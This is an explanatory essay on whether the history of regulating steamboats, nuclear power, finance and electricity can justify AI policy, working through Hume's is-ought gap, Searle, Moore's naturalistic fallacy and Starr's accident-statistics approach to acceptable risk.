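# Can the history of technology regulation show what AI policy ought to be?

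## How AI policy debates use the history of other technologies

Steam engines, medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and the internet were all once new and dangerous technologies, and each set off disputes over who should make the rules and how strict those rules should be. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) policy often base a recommendation on one of these disputes, such as setting up a licensing agency, letting the industry police itself, or passing no new law yet. The question is when an account of the past is a good basis for advice about the present.

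Here is a short example. Boilers on steamboats kept exploding until inspectors had the power to stop unsafe boats, so governments ought to inspect AI developers as well. (The real history behind it is that of the American steamboat laws of the nineteenth century.) Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Historical premise: steamboat boilers often exploded, and explosions became rarer after inspectors gained the power to keep unsafe boats in port.
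2. Causal premise: explosions became rarer because of the inspectors.
3. Similarity premise: AI development resembles steamboats in whatever made inspection work, so inspecting AI developers would prevent harm too.
4. Value premise: preventing that harm is worth what inspection costs, and governments ought to choose inspection over the other policies open to them.

These premises imply that governments ought to inspect AI developers. The next sections test the premises, first in general and then on real cases.

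Any of the four can fail while the others hold. The records might be bad, perhaps because newspapers stopped reporting explosions. Or the records might be accurate, but boilers became safer because builders learned to make better iron plate, not because of inspections. To rule that out, a historian needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Inspections might also have worked only because a boiler bursts at a certain pressure and an inspector can test for it. In that case, whether inspections would work for AI depends largely on whether anyone can run a comparable test on an AI model.

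The value premise differs from the others because it combines questions of fact with a value judgment. The cost of inspection and the number of injuries it prevents are matters of fact, however hard to estimate. Whether preventing those injuries justifies the delay is a value judgment, and two people who agree on every number can still disagree about it. The premise also has to address other policies, because inspection could be worth its cost and still be the wrong choice if making boat owners pay for every death would have saved as many passengers for less money.

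### Descriptive and normative, valid and sound

A descriptive claim is about what is, was or will be the case. "Explosions became rarer" is descriptive even if it is false. The similarity premise is also descriptive, because it is a prediction. A normative claim is about what ought to be done or what is good. In the boiler argument, only the value premise and the conclusion are normative. The historical and causal premises together form a historical reconstruction, which is an account, drawn from records, of how people governed a technology and why events went as they did.

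An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have false premises. For example, "every boat that passed inspection was safe; this boat passed inspection; so this boat was safe" is valid even if the inspectors passed every boat, safe or not. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.

The one-sentence version of the boiler argument is not valid, because someone could accept every claim about boilers and still deny, without contradiction, that governments ought to inspect AI developers. The four-premise version is valid, but all four premises need defending. A reader who is 80 percent confident of each premise, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 41 percent confident that all four are true (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Premises are rarely independent, so the figure is rough, but it shows how an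 argument can seem plausible at every step and still be weak as a whole.

An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. If it turned out that better iron plate, rather than inspection, had made steamboats safer, the boiler argument would fail, but inspecting AI developers might still be a good idea for another reason.

### Opposite policies from the same past

In 2025 and 2026, people used the history of technology and industry to defend nearly every position on AI regulation, and sometimes used the same episode to defend opposite positions.

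Some proposals for AI policy draw on financial regulation. Gruver (2026), in *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*, recalls that President Franklin D. Roosevelt refused to nationalise the banks and worked with Congress on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under the Act, the industry's own organisations write and enforce rules, and a federal agency approves their decisions. Gruver, a retired partner at Goldman Sachs, wants the same arrangement for AI companies, as an alternative to a federal takeover or the present lack of rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation and oversight, is instead modelled on the federal supervision of large financial institutions and nuclear plants, and would put independent examiners inside AI companies.

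Nuclear technology is a popular comparison; a review by Hatz covers 43 examples. David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wants AI companies to copy the layered safeguards of nuclear power and aviation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes Robinson as saying that releases of the most advanced models need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI firms are "hostages of one another", since one firm's recklessness can push the rest to follow. Bhardwaj says they could adopt the nuclear industry's model of self-regulation now, but considers government regulation essential too.

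The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission a monopoly over atomic research in the United States. In *Who should hold the keys?*, Berger (2026) recounts a conversation in which Marshall Herskovitz cited the act in favour of federal control of AI, saying that private companies did much of the building under federal control and the country still led the world. Michael Lind uses the same commission as a warning in *How should AI be regulated?* (2025), an essay in The Spectator Australia. He writes that many energy analysts blame the concentration of authority in the commission and its successor for the slow licensing of new American reactors, and he concludes that no single agency should regulate all of AI.

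Lind would have governments regulate AI use by use, with electricity as the preferred model. Building codes came to cover wiring, and product rules came to cover toasters. No industrial country around 1900 set up a Department of Electricity with one code for everything that used a current.

Critics of AI regulation cite the steam engine too, as supporters of inspectors do. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, described AI as a new industrial revolution "on par with the invention of the steam engine" and warned that it would never happen if overregulation kept innovators from taking risks (Newsday, 2025). John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, made a similar argument about aircraft on a Cato Institute podcast. He said that early aeroplanes were dangerous, but no regulator told Orville Wright which way to set the flaps.

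Other writers appeal to the history of technology as a whole. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, finds that history reassuring because technology has made lives better. Basharzad (2026), in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, points out that fear of machinery goes back at least to the economist David Ricardo, who worried during the Industrial Revolution that machines could harm workers. Basharzad recommends doing nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, write that past efforts to regulate emerging technologies were "far from universally successful", and they expect AI to be even harder to regulate.

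These writers differ in how much of the four-premise argument they spell out. Gruver addresses all four premises. The historical premise concerns the 1934 act. To support the causal premise, Gruver contrasts American capital markets, which flourished under self-regulation, with European ones, which struggled under centralised rules. Gruver then compares AI to finance in the early 1930s because it is largely unregulated and faces calls for a takeover. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed in June 2026 that the public own half of the largest AI companies. The values Gruver appeals to are competition, innovation, protection of the public and an American lead over China.

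Cochrane's remark about Orville Wright contains only the history. To reach a policy, a listener has to add that leaving the Wrights alone helped aviation, that AI is like an early aeroplane in the ways that matter, and that aviation's benefits justified the early crashes. Cochrane provides part of this later in the conversation, when he says that people found and fixed airline safety problems along the way. Adding unstated premises is normal and fair, since people leave premises out when they talk. The added premises should be ones that the speaker would accept and that make the argument valid, and the next step is to ask whether they are true.

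### Three kinds of historical study

The history in these arguments comes in three forms, and each suits a different sort of claim.

A single-case study follows one technology or law through the records. It can establish the order of events, what the people involved wanted and feared, and sometimes the steps by which a rule took effect. One case is also enough to prove that something is possible. Gruver, for example, writes that the American financial industry's self-regulation "shows it can be done." Judging how often self-regulation works would also require knowing about the industries that tried it and failed.

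A comparison sets several cases side by side, preferably ones with different rules. Lind compares three: electricity, with separate rules for each use; atomic energy, with one agency for everything; and the early internet, where Congress in 1998 barred certain state and local taxes for three years. Lind thinks online businesses never needed this favour. Researchers can learn more about causes from a comparison than from a single case, because they can see whether outcomes change when the rules do. But the technologies also differ in other ways, as a reactor and a toaster do, which makes it hard to tell whether the rules caused the difference in outcomes.

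A statistical record counts the same kind of event over many years, places or machines. When the events are the outcomes of an industry or a set of rules, such as accidents, deaths and costs, people call it a track record. A track record needs to count the cases where something could have gone wrong as well as those where it did. Suppose that 20 boilers burst in a year when 500 steamboats were running, each with one boiler, and 30 burst in a later year when 1,500 were running. The number of explosions rose by half, while the rate fell from 4 percent to 2 percent. Someone could cite the rise in explosions to argue that steamboat rules had failed, or the fall in the rate to argue that they had worked.

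Cochrane relies on historical statistics when he says that long-run American growth has mostly stayed between 2 and 3.5 percent a year and that even the biggest inventions never pushed it to 10 or 15 percent. Such data show how large past changes were but seldom explain them, so researchers often study individual cases to find the causes.

### Three kinds of conclusion

The recommendations also differ in kind, and they do not all need the same support.

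Some writers use the history of other technologies to recommend a policy for AI, such as Gruver's self-regulating body, Robinson's layers of safeguards, or the examiners in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. Such a recommendation is justified only if the policy did good in the past and there are reasons to expect that it would do good again under different conditions.

Other arguments use history to show what to avoid. Lind rejects a single AI agency, and Cochrane rejects a system in which companies must get a regulator's approval before they release a model. Such an argument has to show that a past policy did more harm than it prevented. If it succeeds, it rules out only one option. Lind's case against the atomic energy commission would not by itself support regulating AI use by use; the electricity example supports that.

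The remaining form, "this much risk is acceptable", concerns a level of danger more than any particular policy. Regulators often express such a judgement as a risk threshold, a level of risk above which they require action or forbid an activity. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a scale of hazard levels for AI models, with stronger safeguards at each step. The scale is copied from the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and from the biosafety levels for laboratories. Lind quotes a complaint from the Trump administration that the nuclear regulator tried to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks". The administration was objecting to the regulator's threshold, because it thought that the regulator was guarding against dangers too unlikely to be worth the cost.

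With good enough records, a historian could work out how likely a steamboat passenger was to die on a trip in 1850, and could show that people kept buying tickets. Anyone who wants to use that risk of death as a limit for AI would also need to argue that the passengers were right to accept it, or at least that people today ought to accept a risk as large.

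## Whether an "ought" can follow from an "is"

The one-sentence boiler argument goes straight from a fact about steamboats to advice about AI. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about this kind of jump in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that every author on morality he had read began with ordinary reasoning about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", then switched without warning to sentences that all contained "ought" or "ought not". Since "ought" expresses something new, Hume wanted an explanation of "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it, which seemed to him inconceivable. He thought that a little attention to this point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

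Scholars still argue about what Hume meant. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads the passage as a point about logic. On this reading, Hume wanted to show that nobody can prove the basic principles of morality by reason alone. He thought he had already shown that none of them is self-evident, and he wrote the passage to rule out deducing them from truths of another kind. Colin Drummond, who taught Hume logic at Edinburgh, told his students that the conclusion of a valid argument only rearranges the terms of its premises. If that is right, an "ought" in the conclusion must come from an "ought" in the premises.

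Hume's law is the thesis that no normative conclusion follows logically from purely descriptive premises. A conclusion follows logically if the argument's form guarantees it, whatever the non-logical words mean. Pigden's example of an argument that fails this test is "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife". If the premise is true, the conclusion must be true, but only because of what "bachelor" means. "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form, but its premise is true and its conclusion is false. The argument about Fritz is valid in form only with the definition "no bachelor has a wife" added as a premise.

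Hume's law rules out deriving an "ought" from facts by logic alone. A stronger claim is that adding true definitions would not help either. Whether this claim holds depends on whether anyone can define words like "good" and "ought" in descriptive terms, which is the subject of Moore's naturalistic fallacy.

Hume's law also leaves open whether there are moral facts. The philosopher Max Black took Hume to mean that only statements of fact can follow from statements of fact. *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis* treats this reading as a mistake. Someone can believe it is a fact that cruelty is wrong and still accept Hume's law, which rules out only deducing that fact from non-moral ones.

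### Prior's either-or argument

The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law in 1949 and attacked it in 1960. *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (Pigden 1989) gives a simplified version of his best-known example. The premise is that the English commonly drink tea. The conclusion is that either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The argument is valid because an either-or sentence is true whenever one of its halves is.

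Prior then asks whether the either-or sentence is normative. If it is, he has deduced a normative sentence from a fact about tea. If it is not, he can combine it with another descriptive premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England. The two imply that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly normative. Hume's law seems to fail either way.

Pigden replies that the argument's validity does not depend on the "ought" in its either-or conclusion. The argument is just as valid with "are hedgehogs" in place of "ought to be shot", but nobody would say that Prior had discovered something about hedgehogs. Pigden proves that, throughout ordinary logic, any word that appears in a valid argument's conclusion but not in its premises can be replaced by another of the same grammatical type without making the argument invalid. If a replacement could make the conclusion false while the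 premises stayed true, so could reinterpreting the original word to mean the same as its replacement. The original argument would then not have been valid in form.

Prior's method also applies to the history of technology. "Steamboat boilers exploded" implies that either steamboat boilers exploded or governments ought to license AI developers. It also implies that either steamboat boilers exploded or governments ought to leave AI developers alone. A government could accept both conclusions and still not know whether to license AI developers.

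### Russell's proof

Pigden's proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word. Many logicians treat it as a logical word, like "not" or "all", with rules of its own, and the proof does not cover their systems. Gerhard Schurz proved a version of Hume's law for such systems in the 1990s. Gillian Russell has since proved another version, which also explains why the law holds.

Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* starts from a standard model of obligation, which consists of a set of possible worlds, including the actual one. Some of these worlds are "superb", meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. "It ought to be the case that p" is true if p holds in every superb world. Changing only which worlds count as superb leaves "Tea-drinking is common in England" true, but can change "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" from true to false. Russell defines a sentence as normative if such a change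 can turn it from true to false, and a set of premises as descriptive if no such change can turn the set from true to false.

Her theorem is that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless their truth guarantees that the conclusion stays true whichever worlds are superb. Suppose there is no such guarantee. Then there is a case in which the premises are true and some change in which worlds are superb makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they are still true after the change, so the argument has true premises and a false conclusion and is invalid.

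Both of Prior's arguments fit the theorem. If tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or sentence is true whichever worlds are superb, so deducing it from the fact about tea falls under the exception. Prior's other argument uses the either-or sentence as a premise alongside "tea-drinking is not common in England". Changing which worlds are superb can make this pair of premises false, so the pair is normative, and the argument derives an "ought" from premises that already contain one.

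The exception matters for policy in one respect. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, then "no government can do this" implies "it is not the case that governments ought to do this", as Mavrodes pointed out in 1964. This argument is valid in Russell's system and falls under the exception, because an act that happens in no possible world happens in no superb world. Historical evidence could therefore refute a recommendation by helping to show that nobody can carry it out, although a list of failed attempts would not be nearly enough to show this.

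Pigden does not accept "ought implies can" as a law of logic. Martin Luther believed that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary and that God forbids some of those acts anyway. Pigden sees no contradiction in this view, though he does not defend it.

Showing that a policy is possible does not show that it ought to be adopted. Gruver's point that Wall Street's self-regulation "shows it can be done" answers the claim that self-regulation is impossible, but gives no reason to want it.

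Russell's theorem also yields other barriers to entailment. For example, premises about the past and present do not entail conclusions about the future. Pigden, reviewing her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2025), uses this parallel to argue that Hume's law does not support the idea that value judgements lack a truth value, since nobody infers from the barrier between past and future that claims about the future are neither true nor false. An argument from history to policy therefore has two barriers to cross. Steamboat records do not entail that inspection would work on AI, or that governments ought to try it.

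### Searle's promise

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tries to cross the gap with a promise:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay.
3. So Jones has undertaken an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to connect the steps, and argues that none of them is a value judgement. Jones's words count as a promise because of how English works and because he is speaking seriously, not acting in a play, and so on. To promise is, by definition, to undertake an obligation. People who have undertaken an obligation have one, and ought to do what it requires, if other things are equal. The final "ought" does not depend on anything Jones wants.

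The derivation is aimed at the stronger thesis that an "ought" cannot be derived from facts even with the help of definitions. Because it relies on definitions, it does not refute Hume's law in its strict form, as Pigden points out.

Critics have attacked several steps in Searle's argument. Judith and James Thomson objected to the phrase "other things are equal". Jones might have a relative who will starve without the money, for example. Saying that other things are equal means that no such obligation outweighs the promise, which looks like a moral claim. Searle answers that if nobody has a reason to offer against paying, there is nothing to evaluate. He also offers to move the phrase into the conclusion, so that it reads "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden thinks this conditional conclusion is still a moral claim, so the Thomsons' objection does not defeat Searle by itself.

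Another objection, which Pigden credits to the philosopher R. M. Hare, is that the "ought" holds only within the rules of an institution. If Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, then under the rules of chess Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece. In the same way, under the rules of promising Jones ought to pay, but the conclusion that he morally ought to pay requires a further premise.

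Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, gives an example that makes the objection hard to dismiss. A master's order to a slave also creates a new "ought". The slave ought to obey according to the rules of slavery, but it does not follow that the slave morally ought to obey.

Others deny that Searle's derivation starts from plain facts. *Facts, Promising and Obligation*, a 1975 reply to Searle, accepts that a promise entails at least a provisional duty, but denies that anyone can establish on purely factual grounds that a person has promised. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, bases an objection on Searle's later view that institutions such as money, marriage and language exist because people collectively accept them, and that every fact about an institution brings rights and duties with it. By that standard, "Jones promised" and even "Jones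 uttered an English sentence" are already evaluative, so the derivation would not begin with a pure "is" even if every step were valid.

Searle distinguishes questions inside an institution from questions about it. Inside the institution of promising, he thinks, asking whether people ought to keep their promises is like asking whether triangles have three sides. His derivation does not answer the separate question of whether people ought to have that institution at all. The same distinction applies to regulation. If a steamboat law required owners to submit their boilers to an inspector, then according to that law, owners ought to have submitted them. But nobody can tell from the law alone whether Congress was right to pass it, or whether a legislature ought to pass a similar one for AI.

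### Black's winning move

Russell also lists Max Black among the philosophers who have rejected some form of Hume's law. Black's 1964 example, like Pigden's, comes from chess. A player wants to checkmate an opponent, and the only way to do it is to move the queen, so the player should move the queen. Both premises are facts, one about what the player wants and the other about the board, yet the conclusion contains a "should".

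Most people would accept the chess argument, but the same reasoning applies to a steamboat captain who wants to win a race and can win only by holding the safety valve shut and letting the pressure climb. It implies that the captain should hold the valve shut. If the form of the chess argument is valid, this argument is valid too.

"Should" has two meanings here. It can be instrumental, as in "if you want to break into a safe, you should bring a drill", which tells people how to get something without recommending that they get it. If Black's "should" is instrumental, the argument works, but its conclusion is only a fact about means and ends, which is consistent with Hume's law. If it refers to what the player ought to do all things considered, the argument needs another premise, that people ought to do whatever gets them what they want, and the captain is a counterexample to that premise.

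Someone defending Black could qualify the conclusion with "other things being equal". The player's wish to win is then some reason to move the queen, and nothing outweighs it. The captain's wish is also some reason to hold the valve shut, but the passengers' lives outweigh it. This is a sensible account of both cases, but it assumes that a person's wishes count for something, which is a normative claim.

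An instrumental ought expresses a real obligation when its aim is one that somebody ought to pursue. Russell's possible worlds show why. Suppose that X ought to happen, so that X happens in every superb world, and that Y is necessary for X, so that every world with X also has Y. Then Y happens in every superb world, and so Y ought to happen. The proof requires the premise that X ought to happen, and it is not enough that someone wants X, however badly.

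The proof also requires that Y be necessary, and most policies are not. If the captain ought to get a sick passenger to hospital, and could do so either at a safe speed or by holding the valve shut, it does not follow that he ought to hold the valve shut. A history of a successful policy usually shows that the policy worked, but not that nothing else would have. When the only means to an end is terrible, people can reject the claim that they ought to pursue the end, instead of concluding that they ought to use those means.

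Many recommendations about AI are instrumental oughts. In his Paris speech, Vance argued in effect that anyone who wants an AI industrial revolution should not overregulate. A listener could agree with that and still support strict regulation, because they would prefer a slower revolution or none.

### Proof and evidence

Hume's law rules out proving an "ought" from facts alone, but it allows facts to count for or against a policy, which is all that most policy arguments need. Inferences from the past to the future face a similar barrier. No record of explosions entails that another boiler will explode, but an engineer would be foolish to ignore the record. It is good evidence, given the assumption that similar boilers behave in similar ways.

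A value premise does the same job in an argument about policy. Suppose a legislator thinks that preventing deaths counts in favour of a rule. For this legislator, evidence that inspectors caused a fall in explosions strengthens the case for inspection, and evidence that better iron plate caused it weakens the case. Another legislator might care only about the fares that boat owners collect. The evidence that inspectors reduced explosions could be irrelevant to that legislator, or even count against inspection if boats lose money while they wait in port. The two legislators can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether those facts support inspection.

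People often leave the value premise out because it is too obvious to mention. A deckhand who shouts that the boiler is about to burst does not have to add that being scalded to death is bad, but that premise is still part of the argument. Srzednicki uses the example of an innocent person in needless distress. It may be obvious both that the person is in distress and that people should relieve distress of that kind, but these are separate points, and the conclusion that somebody ought to help depends on both.

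### The boiler argument with its values stated

The value premise in the original boiler argument mixes facts with values, and the part about choosing inspection over other policies almost repeats the conclusion. The following version separates the facts from the values:

1. Forecast: inspecting AI developers would make certain harms rarer by some amount, at some cost in money and delay.
2. Alternatives: each of the other available policies, including doing nothing, would have certain results of its own.
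3. Ranking: the results of inspection would be better than the results of any alternative.
4. Principle: governments ought to choose the available policy with the best results.

It follows that governments ought to inspect AI developers.

The history of steamboats can support a ranking of AI policies only indirectly, by helping to estimate what each policy would do. The effect of inspection on boiler safety may be evidence for the forecast about AI inspection, and the results where owners had to pay for deaths may be evidence about liability as an alternative. Ranking the policies by these estimates still requires a standard of better and worse.

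The ranking and the principle make up the value premise, and people can reject either one. Someone who expects inspection to prevent accidents but delay new medicines might rank doing nothing higher. Someone else might agree that inspection would have the best results but object that a government has no right to enter a private laboratory without evidence of wrongdoing. That person rejects the principle, so better forecasts would not resolve the disagreement.

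### Does a shared fear of catastrophe close the gap?

One could argue that the gap between "is" and "ought" is harmless in practice, because hardly anyone wants an AI catastrophe. Everyone would then already accept the value premise, leaving only the facts to argue about. This is partly right. Two legislators who both want fewer explosions at the lowest cost can compare the records of different policies, and may well vote the same way.

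Still, "everyone wants to avoid catastrophe" describes what people want, just as "the captain wants to win" does. The argument needs the premise that governments ought to prevent catastrophe. Few people would dispute that premise, but it implies a duty to inspect AI developers only if inspection is necessary to prevent catastrophe, which the history of boiler regulation cannot establish.

Even if inspection were the only way to lower the risk, people would have to decide how much to give up for it. Someone who put preventing boiler explosions above everything else would have banned steamboats, since that was the surest way to prevent them. Likewise, someone who put avoiding an AI catastrophe above everything else would stop AI development altogether if that were the safest course. Anyone who rejects a ban because AI's benefits are worth some danger has already limited what they would give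 up for safety, and wanting to avoid catastrophe does not determine where that limit should be.

The Trump administration's complaint about the American nuclear regulator raises a dispute of this sort. Presumably neither side wants a reactor to melt down, and better data might help them agree on how unlikely a meltdown is. But even if they agreed on the exact probability, they could still disagree about how much more people should pay for electricity to reduce it.

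"Catastrophe" also means different things to different people. One person may have human extinction in mind, another mass unemployment, and a third the loss of America's lead over China, which Gruver wants to protect. A rule that slows American companies might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of losing that lead.

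## The naturalistic fallacy and risks accepted in the past

Hume's law leaves one way to get from facts to values, which is to define the value in terms of the fact. If "good" meant "pleasant", a survey of what people enjoy would also show what is good, without a separate value premise. The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that every definition of this kind fails, and he called the attempt to give one the naturalistic fallacy.

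### Moore's open question

Moore argued that "good" does not mean "pleasant". If it did, asking whether a pleasant afternoon of heavy drinking is good would be the same as asking whether it is pleasant. But people who understand both words can disagree about whether such an afternoon is good, although not about whether it is pleasant. Moore expected every other definition of "good" to fail in the same way, including definitions that refer to something supernatural. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that, like yellow, people can recognise but not define.

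The test also applies to the definition of an acceptable risk as one that society has accepted. Industrial countries accepted asbestos dust in factories for decades. It is still sensible to ask whether that risk was acceptable, and most people would now answer no. Under the proposed definition, the question would be trivial, because it would amount to asking whether an accepted risk was accepted.

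The word "acceptable" makes the confusion easy because it can mean either "able to be accepted" or "worth accepting". John Stuart Mill argued that the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, and that, similarly, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore pointed out that "visible" means "able to be seen", while "desirable" means "worth desiring". Accident records can show that people were able to put up with a risk, but a regulator wants to know whether they ought to.

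Moore objected to defining "good" as "pleasant," but not to claiming that pleasant things are good. Likewise, an analyst who claims that risks people have lived with for fifty years are generally worth taking does not commit the naturalistic fallacy, but has to defend that claim as a value premise.

People also use "naturalistic fallacy" loosely for other mistakes. One is breaking Hume's law, which concerns logical inference, so a person could accept it and still reject everything Moore said about definitions. Another is the appeal to nature, which means treating something as good because it is natural. "This reactor adds less radiation than the local granite, so it is safe enough" is an appeal to nature unless the speaker has some further reason to think the granite's dose is worth tolerating. The genetic fallacy is a separate mistake, that of judging a claim or a rule by where it came from.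 Some pioneers of nuclear risk analysis had worked on the atomic bomb, and anyone who dismissed their methods for that reason alone would commit this fallacy.

### Frankena's objection and the naturalist's reply

In a 1939 article, the American philosopher William Frankena argued that Moore's accusation rests on an assumption that Moore has to prove. A hedonist who says that goodness is pleasantness believes that there is one property with two names, while Moore says that the hedonist has confused two properties. Since this is what they disagree about, Moore cannot call the definition a fallacy until he has shown on other grounds that there are two properties. Frankena added that Moore's motto, Bishop Butler's remark that everything is what it is and not another thing, would rule out all definitions if it ruled out definitions of "good".

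Frankena also denied that the naturalistic fallacy is a mistake in logic. For example, this argument is valid: society has accepted this risk; acceptable risks are by definition those that society has accepted; so this risk is acceptable. Anyone who grants the first premise but rejects the conclusion has to dispute the definition.

Moore uses the open question to attack ethical naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties. Naturalists reply with an example from chemistry. Someone can know what "water" means and still wonder whether water is H₂O, yet water is H₂O. An open question therefore shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same property. Later naturalists such as Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon argued that goodness could be a natural property that people discover by inquiry rather than by analyzing the meaning of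 "good".

If these naturalists are right, facts can settle a moral question when combined with a true identity of this sort. Even so, it is a mistake to identify acceptable risks with accepted ones, because this would mean campaigners against an accepted danger are always wrong until they win and right afterwards. A naturalist would do better to say that a risk is acceptable if the people exposed to it would agree to it, given good information and a real choice. Past behaviour would then be relevant only where people had that information and choice.

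### Starr's accident statistics

The best-known attempt to find a standard of safety in the historical record is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr wrote that society "historically has arrived at acceptable balances of technological benefit and social cost" by trial, error and correction. If so, the balances should appear in accident statistics. Starr was looking for a whole country's revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from what people did rather than what they said.

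He estimated each activity's risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure and its benefit in dollars per year for each person involved. He based the benefit on what people spent on voluntary activities, such as skiing and smoking, and on how much involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, contributed to their income. He then plotted risk against benefit, with a separate curve for each type of activity. He also placed the Vietnam War on the same scale, assuming that Americans expected some long-range benefit from it.

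Starr described three patterns. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit (R ∝ B³), so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. And the death rate from disease seemed to be a psychological yardstick for other risks. As car travel spread to nearly everyone, for instance, its risk fell and then levelled off close to the risk from disease, which Starr thought was probably "a true societal judgement on the acceptability of risk".

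In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) used a computer to fit curves to the same data and found no support for the cubic law.

| Data | Starr's power of the benefit | Otway and Cohen's power | Effect of doubling the benefit, by their figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miners' wages | about 3 | about 1, after subtracting basic pay | risk doubles |
| Voluntary activities | about 3 | 1.8 | risk rises about 3.5 times |
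| Involuntary activities | about 3 | about 6, without natural hazards | risk rises about 64 times |

The result from the wage data depends heavily on a single assumption. Starr had compared miners' accident rates with their whole hourly wage. But people in safe jobs get paid too, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as payment for the work itself and treated only the remainder as compensation for danger. The curve relating accident rates to pay became almost a straight line. They also found that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones although they had fewer accidents, so something other than danger was affecting wages. An earlier paper by Connolly and Mazur had added other kinds of mining and other states, and found no justification for inferring any general relationship.

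The involuntary curve rested on four points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had no benefit to assign to natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. This left three points, and moving any of them would change the curve a great deal. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much of the national income depended on it. Otway and Cohen reached about $100 from the output of the utilities, though they did not say that either figure was right. Under a cubic law, a tenfold change in benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, as large as Starr's whole gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. That gap also varied with the benefit, because the curves Otway and Cohen fitted crossed.

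Otway and Cohen noted that car travel had grown about sevenfold while real disposable income grew about fourfold. People may have bought cars because they could afford them, not because the risk of driving had fallen to the risk of dying from disease. If so, we can't infer a judgement about risk from the level at which it levelled off.

### What Starr said he was doing

The curves matter for policy mainly if someone uses them as a standard, and Starr denied that he had. In January 1970 the biologist Joshua Lederberg used his Washington Post column to object to one of Starr's calculations. Starr had put the deaths associated with conventional electricity at four a year for each million-kilowatt power station. By that standard, a nuclear plant could have an accident every two and a half years, each causing ten fatal cancers, and still qualify. Lederberg called these "the wrong questions for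 risk analysis". He objected that the calculation left out fetal injuries and genetic mutations. It also treated two very different markets as alike, although he could pay extra for safe wiring at home and did not know where he could emigrate to escape a reactor.

Starr wrote back to Lederberg from UCLA within a week that he had "made no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria". He had wanted to describe the historical balance between benefit and risk to gain some insight into the values implicit in it. He meant the power-station calculation to show that owners who want to protect their investment may need a safer plant than the public would demand.

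If the letter describes the paper correctly, the 1969 curves were a shaky historical reconstruction and did not involve the kind of fallacy Moore described. But calling the past balances "acceptable" led some people to use them as a norm. Otway and Cohen complained that others cited the curves without Starr's qualifications, as if they were "quasi-laws" of human behaviour. Starr himself later proposed a limit for nuclear power based on the risks that people normally accept.

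### Asking people instead

Starr's method assumes that society had already reached a balance between risks and benefits that it was content with. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues checked this by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns and nuclear power, and to say how safe each ought to be.

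The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, and they saw little systematic relation between how risky the 30 items were and how much good they did. But when they set acceptable levels of risk, they tended to allow more risk for more beneficial activities. So they shared the principle that Starr had found in the data, that benefits can justify risks, but they did not think that society had been following it. Voluntariness was only part of what mattered to them. The researchers asked about nine features of each risk, including how well people understood it, whether they could control it and how much they dreaded it, and found that the nine reduced to two dimensions, roughly dread and unfamiliarity. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with an online sample in 2016 and found two similar dimensions.

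Seventy-six members of a civic organisation are a poor sample of the country, and giving an opinion in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. The respondents could also be wrong, so a survey of what they think can't establish what ought to be done. The study is still evidence against the idea that accident statistics reflect a balance that everyone is happy with.

In the 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and four co-authors used the term "bootstrapping" for methods that use past risk levels as the standard for the future. Their main complaint was that such a standard carries over whatever was wrong with the past. Accident rates are included in the calculation even if companies hid the danger or the people exposed to it had no vote.

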